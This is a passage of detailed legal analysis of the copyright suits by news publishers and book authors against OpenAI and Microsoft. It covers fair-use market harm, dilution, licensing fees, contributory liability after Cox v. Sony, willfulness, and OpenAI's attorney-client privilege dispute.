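If the evidence on harm is weak on both sides, the burden of proof may decide the issue. The publishers say it falls on the defendants, and Second Circuit law mostly supports them. In the Warhol case in 2021, the Second Circuit held that the party claiming fair use must show that its use doesn't compete in the relevant market. A copyright owner may have to identify the market but doesn't have to prove actual harm. The Supreme Court later reviewed only the first fair use factor, so the Second Circuit's holding on the burden of proof stands.

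The Second Circuit applied the rule in *Hachette v. Internet Archive* (2024), which concerned a nonprofit that lent scanned books online. The publishers offered no data of their own, and the Archive's experts said its lending did no harm. The court still ruled for the publishers, partly reasoning from common sense that few people will pay for a book they can borrow in identical form for free. That inference is much weaker for a chatbot that rarely displays an article's text.

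Microsoft argues, quoting *Kadrey v. Meta*, that once a defendant produces evidence of no harm, the plaintiffs must respond with empirical evidence. This is largely consistent with the burden of proof at trial, which stays with the companies throughout. To survive a defendant's motion for summary judgment, a plaintiff still has to point to something that creates a genuine dispute, and criticizing the other side's expert may not be enough.

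The internal statements could help the publishers most here. To get to trial, the publishers need only evidence from which a reasonable jury could disagree with Goldfarb's study, and a chief executive's testimony together with Microsoft's own measurements looks like such evidence. The companies' best reply is that the dispute doesn't matter because, even if the statements are true, they describe readers lost because the companies' products gave them facts, which copyright doesn't protect. MLex's *Microsoft moves for judgment against news publishers' US copyright claims* (2026) quotes Microsoft's claim that there is "no evidence of market substitution". Microsoft made that claim while its click-through figures were still under seal, and the claim is consistent with those figures only if "substitution" means the replacement of protected expression.

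### Market dilution

The publishers also argue market dilution, a theory that doesn't require a chatbot to repeat anything. Judge Chhabria suggested in *Kadrey* that AI models could flood a market with competing works, even if none of those works infringed. The publishers quote his remark that markets for news articles may be more vulnerable than others.

Dilution is the only theory of harm to readership that applies directly to pretraining, since it concerns everything a trained model can write. PPC Land reports the publishers' calculation that generating a million 500-word articles at OpenAI's published prices would cost about $6,800, or less than a cent each. The Times spends close to $2 billion a year on about half a million works, roughly $4,000 each. As an example of dilution, the publishers cite Prism News, which they say has four employees and runs 200 AI-generated publications, many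 of them posing as local newsrooms.

This proves that the flood of AI-generated text is cheap to produce, but not that it drew readers or advertisers away from the plaintiffs' papers. Chhabria himself thought AI-generated books were unlikely to take many sales from famous authors, and the Times has a similar standing among newspapers. Small local papers are probably more exposed to fake local newsrooms, so the Daily News group may have a better dilution claim than the Times.

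The age of the Times articles also makes market harm harder to prove. Over 95% of the articles at issue predate OpenAI's founding in 2015, and two-thirds appeared before 1981. OpenAI argues that people don't choose between a 1970s article and today's news. The fourth fair use factor concerns the market for the copied works, and cheap generated articles about current events compete with new Times reporting much more than with the archive. A generated article about this week's events also needs a source for them, so the argument again concerns grounding rather than pretraining.

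Most of the legal authority is against the dilution theory. In *Bartz*, Judge Alsup compared the complaint to objecting that schools teach children to write well. OpenAI argues that the Second Circuit counts only harm from copied expression, and quotes a leading treatise that calls the theory "nuts". Microsoft says new non-infringing works are the whole point of fair use. The Copyright Office disagreed in its 2025 report, reasoning that the statute refers to the "effect" of a use on the market without limiting that effect to direct replacement.

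A narrower version of the argument might have a better chance. *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (Sag, 2026), which supports fair use, calls dilution a speculative, collective harm that doesn't fit individual copyrights, but it also accepts that "indirect expressive substitution" may count "in appropriate circumstances". A publisher would presumably need to show that particular generated articles were replacing particular originals, which is much harder than showing that the web is filling up with generated text.

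### Lost licensing fees

The publishers also say they lost the fees that AI companies should have paid them. This argument can become circular, because every unlicensed copier avoids a fee. If the missing fee always counted as harm, the fourth factor would always favor the owner. The Second Circuit therefore counts lost fees only in markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed", and doesn't count them for transformative uses.

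The Second Circuit has ruled both ways on whether lost licensing fees count as market harm. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), an oil company's scientists photocopied journal articles although a clearinghouse sold licenses for such copying, and the court counted the lost fees. In *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006), a publisher printed small reproductions of concert posters in a book on the Grateful Dead after failing to agree on a license price. The court didn't count the fees in that case because the book used the posters as historical evidence.

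On pretraining, the recent cases favor the defendants on balance. Both *Bartz* and *Kadrey* rejected lost training fees as harm. The Delaware judge in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* accepted them, but Ross had built a direct competitor. PayAuthors reports that OpenAI's October brief distinguishes a Third Circuit ruling in *Ross*, so the Third Circuit may have since decided the appeal. Microsoft also argues that a market for training licenses couldn't work because a developer would have to find and pay millions of authors, each of whose works makes up a tiny fraction of the data.

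That practical objection is weaker against five news organizations with lawyers and large archives. David Buttle of Spur, a coalition for publisher licensing, notes in Rijo's article that OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta, Perplexity and Mistral have all signed licensing deals with publishers. The Times licenses its work to one AI company. Microsoft says such deals may only show that companies will pay to avoid lawsuits. That explains some of the deals, but OpenAI licensed part of the Associated Press's archive in July 2023, five months before the Times sued, though authors had already begun suing by then.

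The argument is strongest for grounding. A chatbot that answers questions about this morning's news needs this morning's articles, and relatively few publishers can supply them. Abu-Fadel reports that Microsoft has opened a marketplace where publishers can offer their content to AI companies for a fee. Microsoft would struggle to argue that such a market is impossible, though it can still argue that it doesn't need a license for a fair use. Nadella's testimony that anyone who wants to use paywalled material should license it also supports a claim about lost licensing fees better than one about lost readers. If Stein finds that grounding serves much the same purpose as the articles, the rule against counting fees for transformative uses no longer protects Microsoft.

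The paywall evidence may also fit best under lost fees. Sag argues that getting training material from "unsavory sources" belongs under the fourth factor and isn't a separate use. On that view, an employee who got around the Times's paywall caused harm by not paying for access. In response to the book authors, OpenAI argues that one unpaid copy is too small a loss to matter, which is plainly right for a single subscription. The loss would be larger if the relevant price were that of a commercial license to copy the archive, which the Times could sell and which an ordinary subscription doesn't include.

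## When Microsoft answers for copying done by OpenAI

If Judge Stein rejects fair use for some of the copying, the publishers still have to show that Microsoft is liable for it. Hecht worked for Microsoft, but OpenAI did much of the pretraining. A company is directly liable for copies it makes. It can also be liable for another company's copies through vicarious or contributory infringement, though the Supreme Court sharply narrowed contributory infringement in March 2026. Only contributory infringement depends on the defendant's intent, so what Hecht's remark can prove depends on which claim the publishers are making.

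### Bing, Copilot and other copies Microsoft made

A company that copies an article without permission or a valid defense is liable for direct infringement even if all its employees thought the copying was legal. The publishers therefore don't need Hecht's opinion to prove that Microsoft infringed directly, though it could still matter in deciding whether the infringement was willful.

The clearest direct claims concern Bing and Copilot. Microsoft's crawler, bingbot, copies web pages into the Bing index, which Copilot draws on for its answers. In its proposed June complaint, The New York Times says it lets search engines index its site so they can send it readers, and that it never allowed anyone to use its articles for generative AI. The dispute is partly about whether Microsoft could reuse copies it had made for search. Microsoft's motion in the news cases includes a declaration from Fabrice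 Canel, the product manager most publicly associated with its crawler until he retired in July 2026, according to PPC Land.

In defending Browse, OpenAI says it usually received only Bing's snippets. If so, the text in those instances came from Microsoft's index. Search engines have shown snippets for decades, so Microsoft may have a good fair use defense.

The publishers could also use the allegations about the Bing index and the secret crawler to claim direct infringement. If Microsoft duplicated the index or downloaded the pages, it made those copies itself, and the publishers would not need to show that it encouraged OpenAI to do anything. Microsoft might object that this theory is new, because the June complaint's paragraphs on direct infringement attribute the scraping to OpenAI alone. However, a catch-all paragraph covers all the conduct alleged earlier.

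### Training on Microsoft's supercomputer

Microsoft's responsibility for pretraining is harder to establish. Microsoft built a supercomputer for OpenAI's exclusive use, with more than 285,000 processor cores and 10,000 graphics chips. The Times alleges that the companies "jointly directly infringed" its copyrights by storing and copying the training data on that machine.

The main obstacle is the Second Circuit's decision in *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008). The cable company Cablevision let customers record television programs on its servers. The court held that the customer who ordered a recording made the copy, even though Cablevision owned and ran the equipment. Microsoft can argue that OpenAI was in the customer's position, since OpenAI's engineers chose the text and started the training runs.

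Nadella's public statements support both sides. In July 2023 he said that Microsoft had built the infrastructure while OpenAI was "innovating on the algorithms and the training", which is close to Microsoft's position in court. But in a November 2023 interview he said "we have the data", and the Times also quotes him as saying that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". Microsoft would have to defend any copy of the training data that it kept itself. Nadella may have been speaking loosely, though, because he was reassuring customers about what would happen if OpenAI disappeared.

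In its summary judgment brief against the book authors, Microsoft (2026) says that OpenAI could collect enough text by scraping the internet and had the engineers to use it, but lacked computing power. Microsoft supplied computing power and capital under a partnership that began in 2019. If the publishers are right about the index and the crawler, this account is incomplete because Microsoft also supplied text.

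### Vicarious liability

The Times also accuses Microsoft of vicarious infringement, which depends on control and financial benefit. The Times doesn't have to show that Microsoft knew about the copying, so Hecht's views on whether the copying was moral or legal don't affect this claim. His documents would help the Times here only if they described Microsoft's power over what OpenAI collected.

The financial part of the claim looks fairly strong. The Times alleges that Microsoft invested at least $13 billion in exchange for 75% of the profits of OpenAI's operating company until it had recovered its investment, and a 49% stake after that. The evidence of control is harder to assess because of redactions. The Times says Microsoft had a right that it "never exercised" despite knowing about the infringement, but the preceding pages, which presumably explain the right, are redacted. A right to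 stop OpenAI from using particular data would be much better evidence of control than an investor's ordinary right to information.

Vicarious and contributory liability both require that somebody else infringed directly. If Stein rules that OpenAI's pretraining was fair use, Microsoft can't be liable for helping with it or profiting from it.

### *Cox v. Sony* and its billion-dollar verdict

Before 2026, a copyright owner in New York could prove contributory infringement by showing that the defendant induced the infringement, supplied a product tailored to it, or knew about it and materially contributed to it. In April 2025, Stein let the Times's contributory claims go forward on the third theory, under which an internal document showing knowledge could establish one of the two required elements.

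The Supreme Court eliminated that theory in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Sony and other record companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, for continuing to serve customers it knew were sharing pirated music. The jury awarded $1 billion in statutory damages for 10,017 works, according to the law firm Wiley's *Supreme Court Reverses Cox Communications Copyright Infringement Liability Ruling*. That is about $99,830 per work. The Fourth Circuit threw out the finding of vicarious liability because Cox charged the same monthly fee whether or not a customer infringed. It upheld contributory liability and ordered a new decision on damages, as Stanford's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* recounts.

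Cox's internal emails were damaging. In an earlier case brought by the music company BMG, the Fourth Circuit found that Cox had a policy against repeat infringers but didn't enforce it. According to Mass Law Blog, employees routinely reinstated customers they knew were infringing and put subscription revenue ahead of copyright compliance. Cox therefore lost the legal protection Congress gives internet providers that act against repeat infringers.

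The Supreme Court heard the case on December 1, 2025, and ruled for Cox on March 25, 2026. All nine justices agreed on the result, and Justice Thomas wrote the opinion, according to SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. The Court held that a service provider is contributorily liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A plaintiff can prove this intent in two ways:

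- Inducement: the provider actively encouraged infringement through specific acts.
- A tailored service: the service has no substantial or commercially significant use except infringement.

Internet access has lawful uses, and Cox had not encouraged piracy. Holland & Knight (2026) explain that its contracts prohibited infringement, that it sent warnings and suspended accounts, and that it didn't market its service as a tool for piracy. The emails showed that Cox tolerated infringement for money, but the Court wrote that "mere knowledge" of how customers will use a service is not enough (quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *US Supreme Court sides with Cox Communications in landmark music piracy case*).

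The Court had also agreed to consider whether a contributory infringer acts willfully if it knows that its customers are breaking the law but doesn't know that its own conduct is unlawful. It didn't need to decide that question because it found that Cox wasn't liable.

After the ruling, the head of the record industry's trade association said the evidence showed Cox had "knowingly facilitated theft", according to PBS's *Supreme Court sides with Cox in copyright battle with record labels*. Cox won even though its employees had known that particular customers were infringing. Hecht's reported remarks are much less specific.

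The book authors could argue that Microsoft is unlike Cox because it built a machine for one partner and shared in its profits, while Cox sold the same connection to millions of people. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* quotes the Court's statement that "merely providing a service to the general public" with knowledge of infringement doesn't create liability. But Thomas stated the intent requirement for service providers in general, so Microsoft's closer relationship with OpenAI would probably help the book authors only as evidence of inducement.

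Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but would have preserved other forms of secondary liability. *Getting Online Copyright Right* (Cotropia and Gibson, 2026) says the majority "mangles the ordinary meaning" of intent. In much of the law, people are considered to intend a result if they act knowing it is virtually certain. Stein has to follow the majority, but evidence that Microsoft knew OpenAI was infringing would be much more valuable if the Court had used that definition.

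### The attempt to add scraping software and copied works

On June 11, 2026, OpenAI told Stein that the *Cox* decision barred a contributory infringement claim by four news companies, according to Law360's *Ziff Davis, Inc. et al v. OpenAI, Inc. et al*. Two weeks later the Times agreed to drop its claim that OpenAI and Microsoft had contributed to infringement by chatbot users. But it asked to rewrite its separate claim that Microsoft had contributed to infringement by OpenAI. The Daily News group made a similar request.

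Whitford (2026) reported in *New York Times alleges deeper Microsoft involvement in OpenAI model training* that the Times now wanted to allege that Microsoft had given OpenAI internet scraping software and unauthorized copies of copyrighted works. These are probably the crawler and the Bing index that the publishers described more openly in October. In *The Times's Response to OpenAI's Motion for Judgment on the Pleadings* (2026), the New York Times presents the software and copies as proof of both kinds of intent that the Supreme Court recognized. The Times argued that Microsoft had encouraged OpenAI's infringement through specific acts and that the "principal object" of Microsoft's services was to download copyrighted works.

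The inducement argument was stronger. Giving a partner copies of articles to train on is a specific act that goes well beyond leaving a customer's internet connection on. The Times also claimed that the supercomputer had no significant use except infringement, which is hard to believe because the machine could train a model on any text.

Stein refused the request on August 6. The publishers "have not demonstrated good cause" for such a late change, he wrote, as quoted in MLex's *US judge denies motion to amend contributory infringement claims against Microsoft* (2026). He reasoned that both theories had been available from the start, and that the Supreme Court had eliminated only the one the publishers chose. The Times had said it would rely on documents it already had and needed no further evidence, but Stein thought the change would require reopening discovery into Microsoft's intent and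 into whether its services were tailored to infringement.

Stein ruled on timing and didn't decide whether Microsoft had induced OpenAI to infringe or whether the crawler existed. At Microsoft's request, the Times and the Daily News group withdrew their contributory claims against the company. The Center for Investigative Reporting had already dropped its own. The publishers could try to appeal the August ruling after a final judgment, but appeals courts usually defer to trial judges on late amendments.

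### Microsoft's motion against the book authors

The book authors didn't withdraw their contributory claim, so on September 4 Microsoft asked Stein to dismiss it. In that motion, Microsoft (2026) argues that the authors allege only that it knew about OpenAI's copying and helped by providing money and a supercomputer, and that the Supreme Court has rejected this theory of liability.

The authors point out that they called the machine "bespoke" and "tailored". Microsoft answers that a machine tailored to a customer isn't necessarily tailored to infringement. The authors themselves say that OpenAI could have trained its models on licensed or public domain books, and it could have done so on the same machine. Microsoft's answer is strong, and it would apply equally to the claim the Times tried to add.

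On inducement, Microsoft notes that the authors' complaint doesn't contain the words "induce" or "encourage". It calls the difference between knowing about infringement and actively encouraging it "all-important" after *Cox*. In Microsoft's view, a company that keeps providing computers after learning of the infringement has done only what the Supreme Court allowed.

Microsoft can make this argument without denying that it knew what OpenAI was doing. Hecht's remarks, which the court unsealed 13 days after Microsoft filed the motion, don't weaken the motion. Because Microsoft asked for judgment on the pleadings, Stein must assume that the authors' factual allegations are true and decide whether they amount to a valid claim. The authors can't use documents from discovery to supply an allegation they left out. To add one, they would have to ask permission to amend their complaint, and the August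 ruling suggests that Stein would refuse.

### Awareness of objections and intent to promote infringement

Internal documents can prove inducement. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), film and music companies sued two distributors of file-sharing software. The distributors had pursued former users of Napster, a service notorious for pirated music, and an executive at one of them wrote that the goal was to get sued because a lawsuit would put the company in the news. The Supreme Court treated such messages as evidence of the companies' purpose, whether or not users had seen them. On that reasoning, the publishers wouldn't have needed to show that anyone at OpenAI read Hecht's documents.

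But the messages in *Grokster* described what the companies were trying to achieve, while Hecht predicted how others would react. A company can expect an angry response without wanting anyone to break the law. He could also condemn the practice as theft without Microsoft having encouraged it. Even if the "mockery" remark meant he thought the copying was illegal, it would be evidence of knowledge, and the Supreme Court has said knowledge alone is not enough.

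The remarks also count somewhat against inducement, because a person who calls a practice theft is unlikely to be urging a partner to do more of it. An instruction to send OpenAI more news articles would be better evidence, as would a manager's decision to continue after reading Hecht's warning. The alleged instruction to keep the crawler secret would also be more useful than anything Hecht is reported to have written, because it concerns how Microsoft carried out a specific act of assistance. But secrecy can have an ordinary commercial purpose, such as keeping a partner's plans from competitors.

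Hecht's documents could make such evidence more persuasive if he wrote his warnings before Microsoft handed over the Bing index. Later warnings would not show what Microsoft intended at the time, though they could still be relevant to text it supplied after he wrote them.

The news plaintiffs no longer have a contributory claim against Microsoft, so they would mainly use the remarks to argue that Microsoft's own infringement was willful. The remarks don't fit that argument perfectly, because Hecht's phrase about models "hoovering up" people's work seems to describe pretraining, while the clearest claims about Microsoft's own copying concern Bing and Copilot. The "doom loop" document fits those claims better because it concerns Microsoft's own content strategy.

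## Deciding whether infringement was willful

Willfulness matters only for copying that a court has found to be infringement. Hecht's remarks would then be more relevant than they are to fair use, because willfulness depends on what the infringer knew. The publishers would still have to connect his warnings to the people who decided to copy their articles, and to copying that happened after he wrote those warnings. The publishers apparently haven't asked Stein to decide willfulness on their motion, so a jury would probably decide it.

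### The Second Circuit's test

The test comes from *Island Software v. Microsoft* (2005), in which Microsoft, the copyright owner, accused a New York computer dealer of selling counterfeit copies of its software. The Second Circuit held that an owner can prove willfulness by showing that the defendant actually knew it was infringing, recklessly disregarded the owner's rights, or was willfully blind to them. The district judge had found the dealer's infringement willful without a trial, but the Second Circuit sent that question back because a jury could have found the dealer merely careless.

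In *Bryant v. Media Right Productions* (2010), the same court described recklessness as disregarding the possibility that the conduct was infringement. A distributor had sold digital copies of two albums without the owners' permission, relying on its supplier's promise that the supplier had the rights. The court upheld a finding that neither company had acted willfully.

Willful blindness requires more than carelessness. In *Viacom v. YouTube* (2012), the Second Circuit described it as knowing that something is very probably true and deliberately avoiding confirmation. A manager who heard that a dataset probably contained stolen articles and told the staff not to check would fit that description.

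To show that infringement was willful, the publishers have to prove that a company knew the copying was unlawful or recklessly ignored the risk that it was. TechSpot points out that OpenAI has said it can't train AI models without copyrighted material, so it plainly knew it was using protected work, but knowing that the articles were under copyright isn't enough.

The plaintiffs must prove willfulness, as Stein confirmed in a privilege ruling in the book authors' cases, *Opinion & Order* (Stein, 2026). He also noted that infringement can be neither willful nor innocent. A company that copied carelessly, without knowing it was breaking the law, might fall between the two. Innocence is a separate defense that the infringer has to prove, and it can reduce the damages.

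### How a reasonable belief in fair use can defeat willfulness

A company that honestly and reasonably believes its copying is fair use doesn't know that it is infringing, and it isn't disregarding the owner's rights. If a court later rejects its fair use defense, the company is liable, but its infringement isn't necessarily willful. Courts have sometimes rejected the defense and still found that the infringement wasn't willful.

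The companies have a good argument that their view of pretraining was reasonable. No court had ruled on training a generative model when OpenAI built GPT-3, and the closest appellate precedent in New York was the Google Books decision, which Google won. Since then, two federal judges in California have called training highly transformative, and the Justice Department has agreed with them. These opinions came after much of the copying, so they can't show what anyone believed in 2020, but they make it harder to argue that no reasonable company could have held the companies' view.

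The argument is weaker for grounding than for pretraining. By the time Microsoft launched its chatbot in 2023, courts in New York had already rejected fair use for news excerpts in *Meltwater* and for broadcast clips in *TVEyes*. Microsoft can argue that its chatbot differs from both because it writes its own sentences, but the rulings would still have given its lawyers more reason to worry about grounding.

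The law is less clear when a company's legal position was reasonable but its own employees didn't believe it. The Supreme Court has answered similar questions differently under other laws. In *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), a case about credit reports, it held that a company isn't reckless if it follows a wrong but reasonable reading of an unclear statute, even if there is evidence of bad faith. In *SuperValu* (2023), about pharmacies accused of overcharging government health programs, it held that the test was what the defendants actually believed. In *Halo v. Pulse* (2016), a patent case, it also considered what an infringer knew when it acted, so a defense that its lawyers thought of later may not help.

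Hecht's remarks could matter much more under *SuperValu* than under *Safeco*. If Stein followed *Safeco*, a reasonable fair use argument would probably defeat a claim of willfulness, whatever Hecht or his managers thought. If he followed *SuperValu*, the publishers could argue that Microsoft's decision-makers privately doubted the argument its lawyers now make. The Second Circuit's references to actual knowledge and willful blindness seem closer to *SuperValu*. But such doubts would not by themselves prove that Microsoft knew it was infringing, and a company can know that it might lose a lawsuit without being reckless.

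### Separating the copies by company and date

The companies may have copied the same 2005 Times article several times. OpenAI could have received it in the Annotated Corpus and again in Common Crawl. Microsoft could have copied it into the Bing index, sent that copy to OpenAI, and used the article years later to answer a Copilot user's question. Different people decided to make these copies, and they may have known different things, so a jury would have to consider separately whether each copy was willful infringement.

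| Copying | Company | When | Public evidence of what people there knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages used to train the models up to GPT-3.5 | OpenAI | Before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 | Undated messages about a way around the Times's paywall |
| Annotated Corpus | OpenAI | Not public | The license terms |
| Alleged copy of the Bing index given to OpenAI | Microsoft | The index covered 2019 to 2022 | Little with a public date |
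| Bing Chat, later Copilot | Microsoft | From February 2023 | Hecht's documents and the "doom loop" document, all undated in press accounts |
| Browse | OpenAI | From March 2023 | Turley's memos of February and June 2023, and publishers' later blocks |
| Training and grounding after the Times sued | Both | After December 27, 2023 | The Times's complaint |

The press accounts don't date Hecht's documents, but one of his remarks contains a clue. He predicted that millions of people would "soon" see the models' use of their work as theft, which makes most sense if he wrote it before the second half of 2023, when well-known authors were already suing. If he wrote it in 2022 or early 2023, it came too late to affect the training of GPT-3 but possibly in time to affect decisions about Bing Chat and later models.

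The "mockery" remark may have come later, if TechSpot is right that it was about winning the lawsuit. Law360 reports that the unsealed documents show employees of both companies acknowledged "for years" that AI tools would probably replace publishers. So the brief draws on documents from a long period, but this doesn't help date Hecht's.

A late warning could still affect damages for articles that Microsoft first copied earlier. The statute provides one award per work for all the infringements in a case. If Microsoft infringed an article innocently in 2019 and willfully in 2024, the later copy could probably raise the maximum for that article. The publishers would have to show that Microsoft copied that article again after the warning. This would be easier for articles that appear in Copilot's logs than for the rest of the archive.

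Continuing to copy after a lawsuit begins isn't automatically willful infringement. Otherwise any copyright owner could make continued copying willful just by suing. But a complaint makes it harder for a company to say it hadn't considered the risk, so a jury would look at whether the company had a serious reason to think the complaint was wrong.

### When an employee's knowledge counts as the company's

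A court could admit Hecht's documents as Microsoft's own statements under the hearsay rules without accepting that Microsoft shared his opinion. Microsoft has more than 200,000 employees, and some of them presumably thought that training on web pages was fair, so the company can't have shared every employee's opinion.

Ordinary agency law treats a company as knowing facts that its employees learn on the job, if those facts matter to their duties. Hecht wrote in his own voice that almost nobody had published their work for this use and that nobody was paying them for it, so a jury might treat Microsoft as having known both facts. His "mockery" remark, however, is a legal opinion, and Microsoft would say that the opinions that matter are those of the people who decided what to copy.

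The Second Circuit required such a connection in *Jackson v. Abernathy* (2020), a securities case. Investors said that employees of a medical company knew its surgical gowns had failed quality tests while the company was telling the public they were safe. The court ruled against the investors because they hadn't provided the "connective tissue" between what those employees knew and what the company said. The legal standard for copyright willfulness is different, but Microsoft could make a similar objection. If Hecht's team didn't choose the data, and the people who did never read his documents, his warnings are weak evidence of why Microsoft copied anything.

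The publishers may already have the missing evidence in the court file. An email would show who received the documents, and a reply or meeting notes might show what the recipients thought. What the recipients did next would matter even more. If a senior manager read Hecht's warning and told him to stop raising the subject, a jury could reasonably see that as willful blindness. The warning would help Microsoft if the manager instead ordered a review and then changed how Copilot used articles.

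Many managers would have responded by asking a lawyer, which is usually the responsible thing to do. But Microsoft may not want a jury to see the lawyer's answer. If the lawyer said the copying was probably legal, Microsoft couldn't use that advice in its defense without also revealing related advice, some of which might be less favorable.

Statements by decision-makers avoid much of this difficulty. Turley ran ChatGPT, so the publishers don't have to prove that his memos reached the person in charge. But the memos are about users not clicking links, so they show that he expected competition with publishers, not that he thought the copying was illegal. The journal of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, could be more direct evidence. In March 2026, Magistrate Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to give parts of it to the newspapers and authors, according to Bloomberg Law. If he wrote in those parts that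 he thought OpenAI was breaking the law, they would be far better evidence of willfulness than Hecht's remarks. Bloomberg Law's article doesn't describe their contents.

### The fight over OpenAI's legal advice

The most important rulings on state of mind in this litigation came from a dispute over pirated books. In 2018 an OpenAI employee downloaded books from LibGen, and OpenAI used them to make two datasets, Books1 and Books2. OpenAI trained GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the datasets and deleted the datasets in mid-2022. In March 2024 its lawyers wrote to the authors that OpenAI had stopped using the datasets in late 2021 and had deleted them "due to their non-use".

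The authors suspected there was more to it. In January 2025 they questioned Michael Trinh, an OpenAI lawyer testifying on the company's behalf. He said the decision had involved legal counsel, and OpenAI's outside lawyers told him not to answer further questions because of attorney-client privilege. The privilege lets a client refuse to disclose confidential discussions with a lawyer held to get legal advice.

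OpenAI's position then became confusing. At a hearing in May, its lawyers said they wouldn't stop the authors from asking about non-use. In June they withdrew the 2024 statements and submitted versions that didn't mention non-use. In July, after Trinh's second deposition, they told the authors that OpenAI didn't believe there were any non-privileged reasons for the deletion.

On November 24, 2025, Wang ruled that OpenAI had waived the privilege. She thought OpenAI had disclosed one reason while hiding the rest, and had made its privilege claims a "moving target". Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* reports that she said it "strains credulity" to call the reasons privileged, since the privilege doesn't protect facts.

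The part of her ruling with the widest consequences concerned willfulness. The authors had accused OpenAI of willful infringement, which OpenAI denied. Wang reasoned that denying willfulness amounts to arguing good faith, and that OpenAI couldn't argue good faith while withholding legal advice that might show the opposite. According to the law firm Sterne Kessler, she ordered OpenAI to hand over its 2022 communications about the deletion and all its internal references to LibGen, and to let the authors question its in-house lawyers.

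Wang offered to let OpenAI keep the privilege if it gave up its good-faith defense and "any factual arguments" against willfulness, according to the passage quoted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World. Accepting would have left OpenAI with almost nothing to argue about willfulness, even though the authors have the burden of proof.

OpenAI took its objections to Stein instead. At a hearing on January 16, 2026, its lawyers told him, "we are not presenting a good-faith defense," and said they would rely on other arguments, such as fair use. On February 6, Stein set aside Wang's entire order. He found that the statements about non-use hadn't revealed any legal advice. He called some of OpenAI's later wording "inartful" and one of its instructions to Trinh improper, but didn't think this justified taking away the privilege.

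Stein distinguished between denying willfulness and offering an innocent explanation. A defendant doesn't rely on legal advice merely by requiring the plaintiff to prove the accusation. But if he testifies that he thought his actions were legal, he makes his understanding of the law an issue, and the other side is entitled to find out what his lawyers told him. The Second Circuit had made the same distinction in *United States v. Bilzerian* (1991), a fraud case in which the defendant wanted to testify that he thought his conduct was legal without revealing his lawyers' advice.

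### What OpenAI gained and gave up

OpenAI kept its lawyers' messages about LibGen secret and avoided having the authors question those lawyers under oath. It can still contest willfulness, because Stein rejected, in a footnote, Wang's condition that OpenAI abandon all factual arguments on the subject. OpenAI can make such arguments unless they put its beliefs about legality at issue, as they would if employees testified that they thought their work was lawful.

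The jury probably can't hold OpenAI's silence about its legal advice against the company. In *Nabisco v. PF Brands* (1999), a trademark case, the Second Circuit refused to infer bad faith from a company's decision to keep its lawyer's opinion private.

In return, OpenAI lost the simplest answer to a charge of willfulness: an employee telling the jury, "We thought this was fair use." If the plaintiffs show the jury a worried message from an OpenAI researcher, the company can question its date or meaning, or show that the researcher had nothing to do with the data, but it can't call the researcher's boss to say that everyone believed the copying was legal. OpenAI also gave up the right to argue that any infringement was innocent.

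OpenAI may still be able to argue that the law was unsettled. It could cite the Google Books decision and say that the risk of infringement wasn't obvious enough to make the copying reckless. Because this argument is about the state of the law, it doesn't require anyone to testify about what OpenAI believed. But if the companies have to show that their belief was honest as well as reasonable, the argument would help only with reasonableness. Stein's order doesn't say how much of this argument OpenAI can make, and the plaintiffs would certainly object if OpenAI's lawyers started telling the jury what the company "understood".

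The authors can also tell the jury that OpenAI destroyed two collections of pirated books. OpenAI will have no explanation to give, because it has said it won't offer any non-privileged reason for the deletion in this litigation. ChatGPT Is Eating the World points out an awkward contrast with *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which Judge Alsup faulted Anthropic for keeping pirated books permanently. Here, Wang thought that deleting them could be evidence of willfulness. OpenAI has since recovered versions of both datasets and given them to the authors, who say they are incomplete.

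This was probably a good trade for OpenAI. The messages it protected might have shown exactly what it knew about LibGen, and a jury would probably care more about pirated books than about an employee's assurance that he meant well. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein reverses Magistrate Judge's ruling on OpenAI's attorney-client privilege* calls the decision an important precedent for willfulness in all the AI copyright suits. Judges elsewhere don't have to follow it, but other AI companies now have an example of how to deny willfulness without disclosing their legal files.

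### Whether the same limits apply in the news cases

The February ruling formally covers only the class actions. Its caption lists five case numbers, but not the Times's. Orders that apply to the Times usually name its case. One example is the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025).

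In practice, OpenAI has taken almost the same position against the publishers, since it dropped its reasonable-belief defense in their cases late in 2025, probably because of the privilege dispute. According to Loeb & Loeb, the authors had argued that OpenAI waived the privilege partly through its defense of innocent or non-willful infringement. Keeping such a defense in the news cases would have invited the same argument there.

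OpenAI would find it difficult to restore the defense. It would need Stein's permission, and in August 2026 he refused to let the publishers make late changes to their own claims. The publishers could also argue judicial estoppel, a rule against winning on one position and then adopting the opposite one. Even if Stein allowed the change, the publishers could demand OpenAI's legal advice about news articles, which would put OpenAI back where it was before he ruled.

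None of this binds Microsoft, because Stein's order defines "OpenAI" as a list of OpenAI companies and the promise at the January hearing came from OpenAI's lawyers. As of early December 2026, there was no public report that Microsoft had made a similar promise or said that it would present a good-faith defense. Microsoft argues fair use in its September motion, but a company can do that without saying what its executives believed at the time.

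Hecht's comments make Microsoft's choice harder. If it says nothing about its beliefs, his may be the only opinion about fair use from inside Microsoft that the jury hears. If an executive testifies that the company considered his concerns and thought the copying was legal, the publishers can ask what its lawyers advised. Microsoft has also said publicly that his comments "are not a legal analysis," which raises the question of what its legal analysis was. If it answered that in court, it would probably waive attorney-client privilege on the subject.

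Microsoft could try to use public statements instead, such as Mustafa Suleyman's 2024 remark that content on the open web had long been fair use. But he joined Microsoft that March, after much of the copying, and using his opinion to prove Microsoft's good faith would raise the same problem. PPC Land reports that Microsoft's motion also includes declarations from several employees, including Sarah Bird, but doesn't say whether any of them discuss the legality of the copying.

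### The license on the Times Annotated Corpus

The license on the Annotated Corpus, which limited OpenAI to non-commercial uses, may be the best evidence of willfulness that the Times has made public. According to PPC Land, OpenAI got the corpus from the Linguistic Data Consortium, an organization that distributes text and speech collections to researchers.

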